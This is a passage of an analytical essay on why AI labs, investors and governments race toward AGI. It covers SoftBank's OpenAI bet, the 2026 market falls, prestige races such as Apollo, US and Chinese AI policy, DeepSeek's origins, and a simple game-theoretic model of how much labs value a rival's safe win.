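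The claim that AGI promises can't be checked has also become less plausible. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that deep hype often attracts money "without delivering tangible progress". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. For software tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. That month's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude's help, is also hard to dismiss as vague. In 2011, Legg estimated a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. That date is now close enough to check the prediction, although people will certainly argue about what counts as AGI.

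But no benchmark result shows that AI will end scarcity or, as Son hopes, bring happiness to everyone. Investors are paying partly for these grander promises, to which the critics' account still applies.

Revenue only partly explains OpenAI's valuation. Customers were paying OpenAI at a rate of more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and businesses don't buy programming tools because of beliefs about the future of civilisation. But the valuation of $852 billion a few months later was roughly 40 times that revenue, so most of it depended on growth that hadn't happened yet. According to *Softbank-Aktie* (2026), OpenAI's revenue was about 20 per cent below plan in the last quarter of 2026 and had hardly grown since September. Customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google, which would be bad for SoftBank but would be very weak evidence about whether AGI is near. The sceptics may still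 be right that investors have paid too much for OpenAI, even though they were wrong that it had no business.

In *Boom* (2024), Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber defend certain bubbles as a way to get people to build things that depend on each other. A data centre is useless without a power station, and nobody wants to build a power station for a data centre that may never open, so neither gets built if each side waits for the other. A bubble makes both groups of builders overconfident at once, so they all start, and what they build is still there after many of them have lost their money. Hobart and Huber distinguish these bubbles from ones like the American housing boom of the 2000s, in which people bet that existing trends would continue.

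Son's strategy fits the theory closely, since he is investing in models, chips, data centres and robots together. He has made the historical argument himself. Tangermann quotes him as saying that electronics and motor companies crashed in 1929 and then grew for a century.

There are two problems with applying this to AI. First, railways and fibre-optic cables stayed useful for decades after the investors who paid for them went bankrupt, but AI chips become outdated in a few years. If investors stopped paying in 2027, the power stations would stay useful much longer than many of the chips. Second, Hobart and Huber treat getting everyone to build at once as the benefit of a bubble. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted labs to slow down together, and a bubble makes that harder by giving thousands of investors, suppliers and lenders a reason to want the labs to hurry.

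### When AI shares fell

The autumn of 2026 was a test of whether conviction drives the race. If it does, spending should hold up when share prices fall, because a lower share price doesn't make AGI less likely.

Five companies planned to invest up to $828 billion in capital projects during the year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon expected to invest $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations generated in cash. Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent after it reported its results, even though its revenue had grown by a quarter (Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*). On 30 October,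 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology, lost more than $1 trillion in value.

The Next Web reported that the broader Nasdaq Composite then fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. According to 24/7 Wall St., chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly lower than it had been a month before.

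*Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled in late October that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips. Those plans were part of what frightened investors and helped cause the fall in share prices, so they aren't evidence of how the companies responded to it.

SoftBank's last $10 billion payment to OpenAI is similarly weak evidence that Son held firm as SoftBank's shares fell. It shows that SoftBank kept to an agreement he had signed in February. SoftBank made the payment on 1 October with money it had raised by selling bonds in September (每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026)). Its shares had fallen by as much as 13 per cent on 14 September, but the worst of the falls came after the payment.

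Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, connects the fall in SoftBank's shares in September with calls to slow AI development, which Amodei and then other lab leaders had just made. Investors seem to have worried that the labs might mean what they said, which fits poorly with Belsunces Gonçalves's suggestion that frightening talk about AI mainly serves to attract money. But investors' views on caution were not very stable, since they bought Anthropic's shares in record quantities in November and pushed the price up when Amodei delayed the company's next model.

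By 12 November, Wall Street analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI spending, while companies that rent out computing power said customers were queuing for years ahead (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). One Wall Street veteran quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) thought limits on spending would be healthy because they would make the boom last longer.

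The queues make the test harder to interpret. If customers have already reserved the computers, a company with no opinion about AGI would keep building them, and so would one that feared falling behind its rivals. The belief, profit and coordination accounts all predict continued spending, so we can't use it to decide which is right. Deep cuts would have been more informative, because they would have shown that believers had too little conviction, or too little money, to keep the race going at its old speed.

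The 2022 fall in technology shares suggests that a downturn can pause this kind of investment. When SoftBank's main fund reported a record loss that year, Masayoshi Son announced that he was going into "defense" mode, and he returned to "offense" the following year. His belief in superintelligence apparently took shape during the pause, but he needed lenders and rising asset prices before he could act on it.

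By early December 2026, only about five weeks had passed since the first big drop, too little time for builders to abandon half-finished data centres. The fall was also mild compared with the Nasdaq's 78 per cent loss between March 2000 and October 2002. Budgets for 2027 will be better evidence, particularly if borrowing gets more expensive and the queues for computing power get shorter. Google and Meta could keep funding their spending from their older businesses for some time. OpenAI has no older business, and its largest backer has a loan that may fall due if OpenAI's shares lose too much value, however strongly Son believes in the company.

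## National pride: the United States, China and DeepSeek

SoftBank can keep paying to lead in AI only as long as its lenders agree to fund it. A government can use taxes, and it can also help its companies without spending anything by leaving them unregulated. American and Chinese leaders have each said that their own country should lead the world in AI. They may fear what the other country would do with the technology, expect to earn money from it, or want people to admire their country for coming first.

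### How prestige differs from security and wealth

Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, defines a state as having prestige if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality, such as technical skill. National pride is how citizens feel about their own country, but it tends to rise and fall with prestige, because it is hard to stay proud of something that everybody else has stopped admiring. Prestige may also bring influence over other states. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer, whom Barnhart cites, thinks this influence is an illusion, though governments have spent a great deal trying to gain it.

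Prestige overlaps with security, since a powerful weapon can both frighten and impress. But the two motives can lead states to build different weapons. In the fifteenth century, rulers competed to build the most powerful cannon and ended up with some that were too big to move with their armies. A ruler who cared only about security would have stopped at a size useful in war.

The table compares the two motives with a third, the pursuit of wealth.

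| | Security | Prestige | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state pays for** | Whatever offsets a rival's military strength | Something rare and dramatic that non-experts understand | Whatever earns more than it costs |
| **Value of a secret success** | Often high | None until people hear of it | Often high |
| **Value of coming second** | High, if matching the rival deters an attack | Low | High, if the market is large |

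A state that feels threatened should answer a rival's new weapon quickly. Barnhart expects a leading state to be slower to defend its prestige, because it is satisfied with the status quo and impressive displays are expensive. It reacts when a country ranked just below it succeeds at something central to the leading state's reputation. By then it feels that its whole position is at risk, so it tends to overspend.

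### The race to the Moon

The American Moon programme is one of the purest examples of a prestige race in history. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower's experts thought it was crude and posed no new military threat. Eisenhower still asked Congress for $1.3 billion in extra defence money, and admitted that two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need for acceleration".

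John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on America's declining prestige. On 12 April 1961 the Soviets put the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into space. Eight days later Kennedy had decided to beat the Soviets but had not chosen a goal, so he asked Lyndon Johnson in *Memorandum for Vice President* (Kennedy, 1961) whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

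NASA's answer, given in Dryden's *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, was that a machine might bring back a piece of the Moon in 1964 and astronauts might land there in 1967. The Soviets were ahead in orbiting the Earth, but a landing would need so much new work that American industry might overtake them. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, picked a landing as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviets. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised that major achievements in space added to national prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value was "marginal or economically unjustified". He ran the armed forces and had every reason to find a military use for the money, so the fact that he did not claim one is good evidence that security was not the motive.

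Kennedy was blunter in private. On 21 November 1962 he secretly recorded a meeting with James Webb, the head of NASA. Webb wanted the United States to lead in space generally, including in science, but Kennedy wanted everything tied to reaching the Moon before the Russians. He said he was "not that interested in space", though Literary Hub's *The political drama that almost grounded Project Apollo* notes that he mainly meant the results of space science, not the programme as a whole. He also complained about a $125 million instrument at Stanford that supposedly made America number one in the world. It was a particle accelerator, but Kennedy couldn't remember that, and a project so obscure was unlikely to raise America's standing with voters abroad, such as those in India.

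He said that if scientists had offered him something on Earth "just as dramatic and convincing as space", such as taking the salt out of seawater, he would have done that instead. He also said he would have traded space for medical programmes or foreign aid, but Congress would not pay for them.

The United States spent the equivalent of $338 billion on the lunar programme over 13 years, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* At the peak in 1966, NASA took about 4.4 per cent of the federal budget (CBS News' *Apollo 11*). Its budget then fell sharply, and the landings ended in 1972 after six successes. The fall began before anyone had landed, partly because developing a rocket costs more than flying it again, so the budget alone doesn't prove that the country lost interest after winning. The decades without another landing are stronger evidence, because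 a government that had found military or commercial value on the Moon would have kept going back. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, describes the funding of Artemis, NASA's current programme, as "a casual stroll turned into a jog" and expects the programme to cost about $105 billion by its first landing, against $290 billion for Apollo in 2025 dollars.

A prestige race over AI differs from the race to the Moon in two ways. AI makes money, so companies would keep building it after a government lost interest. The AI race also has no obvious finish line. Everyone could see who had reached the Moon, but two countries could both announce AGI, under different definitions, and keep racing.

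### American fears and the 2024 commission

American talk of an AI race with China took off in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musk forwarded the plan to his OpenAI co-founders that July. Barnhart thinks prestige may explain why China published such a goal. A state that wanted only a military advantage would have done better to keep the plan secret, since announcing it could provoke the United States into spending more. But a public target can also help a government mobilize its own officials and companies.

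The American security argument became more extreme as AI improved. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI becomes able to do AI research, and the leader then pulls ahead too fast for anyone to catch up. The leader uses its AI to invent weapons and defences that could cheaply disable a rival's forces, perhaps including its nuclear weapons. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own superintelligence. Someone who accepts all this would race even if nobody admired them for winning.

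The Biden administration's limits on chip exports, which began in October 2022, fit this security argument well. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials had begun by worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then came to focus on what China would do if it reached AGI first. Stopping a shipment of chips impresses nobody and costs American companies sales, so pride and profit both explain the limits poorly. (American rivals of Chinese AI companies did benefit, but the chipmakers had more to lose.)

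In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison suggests a concern with security rather than prestige, because the Manhattan Project was secret, whereas the Moon programme was televised. But at least one member of the commission, Jacob Helberg, worked with a company that could expect to profit from such a programme. He advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. This doesn't show that he was insincere or that he swayed the other members.

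### The 2025 Action Plan and the statements of 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Yet several of Trump's officials rejected the belief that AGI was imminent, which had made the race seem so urgent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", a claim that looks much less safe at the end of 2026 than it did when he made it. If officials don't expect AGI soon, their hurry can't be explained by a belief that the first country to build it will dominate the world.

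David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning the chips, data centres and models that American companies sell. This definition is close to market share. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to American technology companies, which wanted to sell abroad and had earned as much as they could from export controls. Most of the Action Plan's measures, including fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI, also suit companies.

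Chip exports are the best evidence of the administration's priorities, because security and sales conflicted. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. A government that thought it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it win. Sacks argued that China would otherwise build better chips of its own, so it was safer to keep Chinese AI dependent on American ones. He may be right, but taking a share of the revenue is hard to explain as a security measure.

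Pride is easier to hear in Trump's later statements. In September 2026, as lab leaders were calling for a slowdown, he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also said that America was "leading China, and all others". The United States has no reason to fear an attack by most of those others, so the boast makes more sense as a claim about rank than about security. This is weak evidence, though, because Trump talks about many things in terms of winning. Earlier in the year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". That could express any of the three motives, since a country that sets a standard gains influence and its companies usually find it easier to comply.

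The American government has not paid for the AI race as it paid for Apollo. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, more than double its request three years earlier but only about 0.03 per cent of federal spending. The five largest corporate spenders planned up to $828 billion of capital projects for 2026, more than twice the cost of the lunar programme. National pride can therefore explain only a small part of the spending. It may have had more effect on regulation, because a government that believes it is in a race is reluctant to slow its own side.

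### Companies that promote the race

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022. *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and three colleagues, collects this and many other examples of how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. One co-author describes the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

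According to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI was citing competition with China as early as 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's advice on the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training AI. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, calls this tactic an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

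Meta's record shows that a company's view of China can change quickly with its interests. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg went jogging around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. In 2018, when senators questioned him about a privacy scandal, he warned that American restrictions on technology such as facial recognition could mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In August 2026, he asked for policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Other campaigns targeted specific laws. In 2024, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

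It is harder to show that companies caused the government's belief in a race. Companies have cited the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Nvidia said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each won under a different president, so the idea of a race can't have decided export policy by itself. It gave each company a patriotic reason for something it already wanted.

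Some of the most influential people also had no obvious financial interest. Officials and researchers who had spent years worrying about catastrophic risks did much to bring about the 2022 limits. Several of them were connected to think tanks supported by the foundation Open Philanthropy. (Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its own main funder.) They seem to have believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. The motives of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, are harder to judge. In 2024 he published an essay arguing that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He may have invested according to his beliefs, but he now profits if other people share them.

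### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger view that the story of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Two of the three authors argued against racing in 2025, so the conclusion supports a position they already held, but much of the evidence is easy to check.

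China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and other parts of the economy, partly because the population is ageing. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's top economic planners have compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, which made many countries rich without making any one of them invincible. The government also hasn't gathered China's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

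Chinese researchers also disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Graham Webster of Stanford says he doesn't see the American "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

But the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are aiming for AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and described superintelligence as the eventual goal. Transformer plays down such ambitions by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. Zhipu is small, though, and Alibaba is a better comparison. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing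 over three years. Amazon expected to invest $220 billion in 2026 alone, roughly 12 times Alibaba's yearly average.

China could also have a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does in public. A government hiding its intentions would not mention AGI in a published plan. A large programme would be difficult to hide completely, because it would need huge numbers of advanced chips, and China has too few even for the companies that ask for them openly. China's efforts to make its own chips are ambiguous evidence of such a programme. It would want its own chips for a race to superintelligence, but it would also want them because the United States has shown that it is willing to cut off the supply.

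China could also want to lead in AI without wanting to be the first to build superintelligence. Its 2017 target of becoming the world leader by 2030 could be about prestige and wealth, and it could meet that target with better robots and more efficient factories. The United States might then be racing toward a goal that China does not share. This would still be a race by Barnhart's definition, which requires only that at least one state base its investments on the other's.

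China might respond in kind. The Action Plan came out while Sacks, the New America researcher, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Fear is reason enough for China to respond, but even an official who doesn't care about superintelligence may resent another country for announcing that it intends to dominate. Several models of an AI race imply that a country that provokes its rival this way defeats its own purpose.

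### Why Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that did most to convince Americans they were in a race, began as a hedge fund's research project. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Hangzhou fund that uses AI to trade shares, and started DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money and no outside investors. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the American export limits of October 2022, so DeepSeek had chips that most Chinese start-ups couldn't get.

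In May 2023 Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the main reason for the project was curiosity about what AI could do, though people looked for a hidden commercial one. He said venture investors were a poor fit because they wanted their money back quickly and he wanted to do research first. His account is good evidence of his motives, since he was little known and wasn't trying to raise money from the public. High-Flyer also could have used AI for trading without building language models and giving them away. But Liang had a reason to emphasize curiosity, because it appealed to the young researchers he wanted to hire.

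He clearly expressed national pride in his second interview with 36Kr, in July 2024. He said that people often put China a year or two behind the United States in AI, but the real gap was between originality and imitation. He said Chinese companies had grown used to taking other people's inventions and making money from applications. He thought that a country as rich as China had become should contribute its own inventions, and that it lacked confidence more than capital. He gave this interview six months before DeepSeek became world-famous, so he did not invent the patriotic motive to suit his later fame. But DeepSeek had already succeeded in China with a cheap model that started a price war, and the interviewer was asking him to explain that success.

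Liang's national pride is less competitive than Kennedy's. Kennedy thought the Moon was worth the money only if Americans got there first. Liang wanted China to be among the countries that make original contributions, which one country can do without others contributing less. He also told 36Kr that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, but he didn't present AGI as a way to defeat the United States.

DeepSeek publishes its methods and lets anyone download its models, which a company working for its country's military advantage would avoid. Liang said that engineers find it very satisfying when others follow their work, and that openness earns a company respect. This sounds like a wish for status among researchers. Openness is also a cheap way for an unknown company to win users, so the motive could be commercial.

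Liang complained about chip bans rather than funding. IT Brief New Zealand reports a debate in which an American supporter of export controls quoted him: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." She took this as proof that the controls were working. The controls may also have pushed DeepSeek to get more out of the chips it had. According to Phenomenal World, they are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese inventiveness as to have held it back.

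### A Sputnik moment

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

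Barnhart had written three years earlier that AI lacked a Sputnik moment because its breakthroughs were hard for non-experts to see and understand. R1 was easy to understand because anyone could try it, and DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of its underlying model cost less than $6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, but it spread much faster than the explanation of what it excluded. As with Sputnik, the technical lead was smaller than the shock suggested, since OpenAI had shown its own reasoning model four months before.

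Washington responded to R1 quite differently than it had to Sputnik, and Congress created no equivalent of NASA. People mostly used R1 to support what they already wanted. David Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, but Trump had revoked it on the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been the reason. Amodei argued that R1 showed the need for tighter export controls. Nvidia's investors, meanwhile, worried that companies might need fewer chips.

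People in China quickly came to treat DeepSeek's success as a national one. Feng Ji, who had produced the country's most successful video game, suggested that DeepSeek's work might change the nation's destiny. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and in February he joined the heads of China's biggest companies at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Local governments and hospitals hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models. Hardly any of these people or institutions had paid for the research or taken a risk on it.

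Pride therefore seems to have been a secondary cause of DeepSeek's work, and much of it came after the company had succeeded. Curiosity and a hedge fund's profits explain how the company started. Liang's wish for Chinese originality probably affected what it attempted. For example, it redesigned parts of its models when it could have copied Meta's. He may have felt the same way in 2023 and not said so.

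State attention then changed researchers' working conditions. In 2025 American news outlets reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel, and that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI researchers from visiting the United States. Governments treat people who know valuable secrets this way, yet DeepSeek publishes much of its work. The success of an open, curiosity-driven lab thus gave China a reason to become more guarded, which makes it look more like the rival that Washington had described.

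Commercial needs have grown as well. Serving millions of users takes chips that researchers would otherwise use for experiments. In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures suggesting that its income could in theory be more than six times its computing costs, but noted that its real income was much lower because most people used its service for free. A company trying to maximise profit would not usually show its customers how far its prices could exceed its costs.

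National pride conflicted with progress most clearly over chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Huawei's only to run the finished model, and launched later than planned. The authorities had a sound security reason to want Chinese chips, since Washington could cut off American ones at any time. But a government that mainly wanted to reach AGI first would have let its best-known lab use whichever chips worked.

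## How beliefs and status change the profit and coordination accounts

DeepSeek began out of curiosity, with money from a hedge fund, and national pride mostly came after the company had succeeded. The other cases combine motives in different proportions. The table shows whether the non-financial motive in each case helps to explain why someone entered the field, how fast they went, or why they did not stop.

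| Case | Motive | Best evidence | What it helps explain | Money and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52** | Curiosity | Scientists' enthusiasm once a workable design appeared | Speed, a little | The government paid, and fear of the Soviets lay behind Truman's order |
| **Neural networks before 2012** | Curiosity | Hinton's decades in an unfashionable field | Entry | Little money and no race |
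| **DeepMind, from 2010** | Conviction, curiosity, ambition | Legg's 2009 plans and a contract over control of AGI | Entry | Google paid for the computers and later set the pace |
| **Belief in machine successors** | Eschatological belief | Witnesses to Page's views | Musk's entry, in reaction to it | No known decision at Google depended on it |
| **OpenAI, 2015–19** | Distrust of Google, later also wealth and control | Private emails and Brockman's journal | Entry | Rivals' budgets set the scale, and investors paid for it |
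| **Anthropic, from 2021** | Conviction | Withholding Claude in 2022 | Entry and failure to stop | It needs investors to stay at the frontier |
| **xAI, from 2023** | Distrust and rivalry | Musk's stated reasons, and his recorded wish for control at OpenAI | Entry | ChatGPT had just revealed a huge market |
| **Meta, 2025–26** | Status | Enormous pay offers after Llama 4 disappointed | Speed | Advertising paid, and a profit-seeker might have done the same |
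| **SoftBank, from 2024** | Eschatological belief | $64.6 billion put into OpenAI, much of it borrowed | Speed | Rising valuations made the next investment easier |
| **US policy, from 2022** | Security and pride | Chip export limits, and Trump's boasts | Failure to stop | Companies used the rivalry with China to argue for what they wanted |
| **DeepSeek, from 2023** | Curiosity, then pride | Liang's interview before he was famous | Entry | Trading profits paid for it |

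Conviction and curiosity explain why labs enter the race more than why they move fast. This pattern may partly reflect the available evidence, because a founder's motives are easiest to see before there is any money to be made. Once a lab is moving fast, it nearly always has a rival or an investor whose pressure could explain the speed just as well.

### Four ways a belief can matter

A belief can replace profit and competition as the cause of a project. Prestige motivated the Moon landings, which had hardly any commercial or military value, and curiosity motivated Hinton's work in the 1980s. Such projects have become rare in AI because frontier models now cost billions of dollars, and few people can spend that much on a conviction.

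More often, a belief starts a race that money and rivals then sustain. DeepMind fits this description, since Google promised to speed up the work even after Hassabis had begun asking for restraint. If work speeds up after a founder changes his mind, his beliefs are no longer sustaining it.

Beliefs can also change how much people value each outcome, and so how they compete. Altman and Musk thought it would be very bad for Google to build AGI first. If they had trusted Google, they would have had much less reason to hurry, even with the same technology and the same rival.

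Finally, a belief can justify what would have happened anyway. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays in which Altman and Amodei present AGI as the outcome of a long historical process. Altman says of the breakthrough that "it worked", which leaves out the people who bet that it would. A profit-seeking company would have built the same models without the essays. But if the justification persuades a talented engineer to accept less pay, it speeds up the lab.

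These roles of belief differ in what would happen if the belief disappeared. A project that rested on belief alone would stop, but a race that belief had only started would continue. If the belief had changed what the outcomes were worth to the labs, they would behave differently. If it had only justified their actions, they would act the same way but need another justification.

### A model of rival value

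A small model shows how much the third possibility can matter. Two labs each choose to go slow or to race. If both go slow, AI turns out safe with probability 0.9. If one races, it wins, and the outcome is safe with probability 0.6. If both race, the probability is 0.5. When the labs make the same choice, each wins half the time. (These numbers are invented.)

A lab gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and *v* if the other lab wins safely. The number *v*, called the rival value, is how good a lab thinks it would be if a rival built AGI safely. A lab with a rival value of 0 thinks that would be no better than a catastrophe, and a lab with a rival value of 1 doesn't mind who wins.

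When both labs go slow, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. When one races alone, it gets 0.6 and the slow lab gets 0.6*v*. When both race, each gets 0.5 × (1 + *v*)/2.

With a rival value of 0, the payoffs are:

| *v* = 0 | Lab B goes slow | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A goes slow** | A gets 0.45, B gets 0.45 | A gets 0, B gets 0.60 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 0.60, B gets 0 | A gets 0.25, B gets 0.25 |

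This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each lab whatever the other does. Both labs race and get 0.25 each, though each would get 0.45 if neither raced.

With a rival value of 0.5, racing is no longer always better:

| *v* = 0.5 | Lab B goes slow | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A goes slow** | A gets 0.675, B gets 0.675 | A gets 0.30, B gets 0.60 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.30 | A gets 0.375, B gets 0.375 |

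Lab A now prefers to go slow if Lab B does, but still prefers to race if Lab B races. Both labs going slow and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither lab gains by changing course alone. Both labs prefer the slow outcome, but in this example a lab should go slow only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. That threshold would be about 79 per cent with a rival value of 0.4, and 25 per cent with a rival value of 0.6.

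With a rival value of 0.8, going slow is best whatever the other lab does:

| *v* = 0.8 | Lab B goes slow | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A goes slow** | A gets 0.81, B gets 0.81 | A gets 0.48, B gets 0.60 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.48 | A gets 0.45, B gets 0.45 |

The dilemma ends when *v* is above 1/3, because 0.45(1 + *v*) then exceeds 0.6. Going slow becomes best even against a racing rival when *v* is above about 0.71, because 0.6*v* then exceeds 0.25(1 + *v*). The three tables differ only in what the labs think of each other. The technology is equally dangerous in all of them, and the labs agree about how dangerous it is.

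Two labs can end up racing even if only one of them can't bear to lose. Suppose Lab B has a rival value of 0 and Lab A has 0.5. Lab B will race whatever Lab A does, so Lab A will race too, although it would gladly have gone slow with a more trusting partner. If Lab A's rival value were 0.8, it would stay slow even then and let Lab B win.

Beliefs about danger also matter. If a lab thought that racing alone would be safe with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, it would have to value a rival's win at about 0.78 of its own, rather than 1/3, before it preferred to go slow alongside a slow rival. A founder who is sure his own team is careful therefore has to trust his rivals a great deal before he will hold back.

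### Adding money or glory

Now give a lab a bonus *b* for winning safely, on top of the 1 it already gets. With a rival value of 0.5, it will race against a slow rival if

0.6(1 + *b*) > 0.45(1.5 + *b*)

which is true for any *b* above 0.5. It would have raced against a racing rival anyway, so if both labs expect such a bonus, the prisoner's dilemma is back.

The labs would behave identically whether the bonus were a trillion dollars or a place in the history books, so nobody could tell from their choices which it was. This is why the cases of Meta and xAI are hard to settle. Founders can also truthfully say they care about safety and still race, because they only have to care about winning somewhat more. With a rival value of 0.8, a bonus of just over 0.12 is enough to make a lab race if its rival races, but restoring the full dilemma takes a bonus above 1.4.

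The incentive to race depends on how much a competitor values a rival's safe win relative to its own. Money lowers that ratio if only the winner gets it, but raises it for an investor with shares in several labs, who makes money whoever wins. Glory is harder to share than money, so it tends to lower the ratio.

A status contest can be worse than a dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calculates each side's payoff by multiplying its rival's capability by a "rivalry coefficient" and subtracting the result from its own capability. If the coefficient is 1 and both sides gain ten points of capability, neither side's payoff changes. The paper has national security in mind, but the formula applies equally well to two founders competing for status. In the two-lab model, someone who hates losing as much as they enjoy winning has a rival value of −1. Two labs run by such people would each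 expect a payoff of exactly 0 whether both went slow or both raced, so they would have no reason to negotiate a joint slowdown. The coordination account assumes that all the racers would prefer a general slowdown, but people who care only about rank may not.

Profits along the way have their own effect. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the think tank RAND, model two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and if either accelerates, both pay a shared risk cost *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance *x* of arriving first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

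(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and otherwise a game with two stable outcomes. If *x* is 0.2 and being first is worth 10 more than being second, for example, the shared cost has to exceed 3 before restraint can hold.

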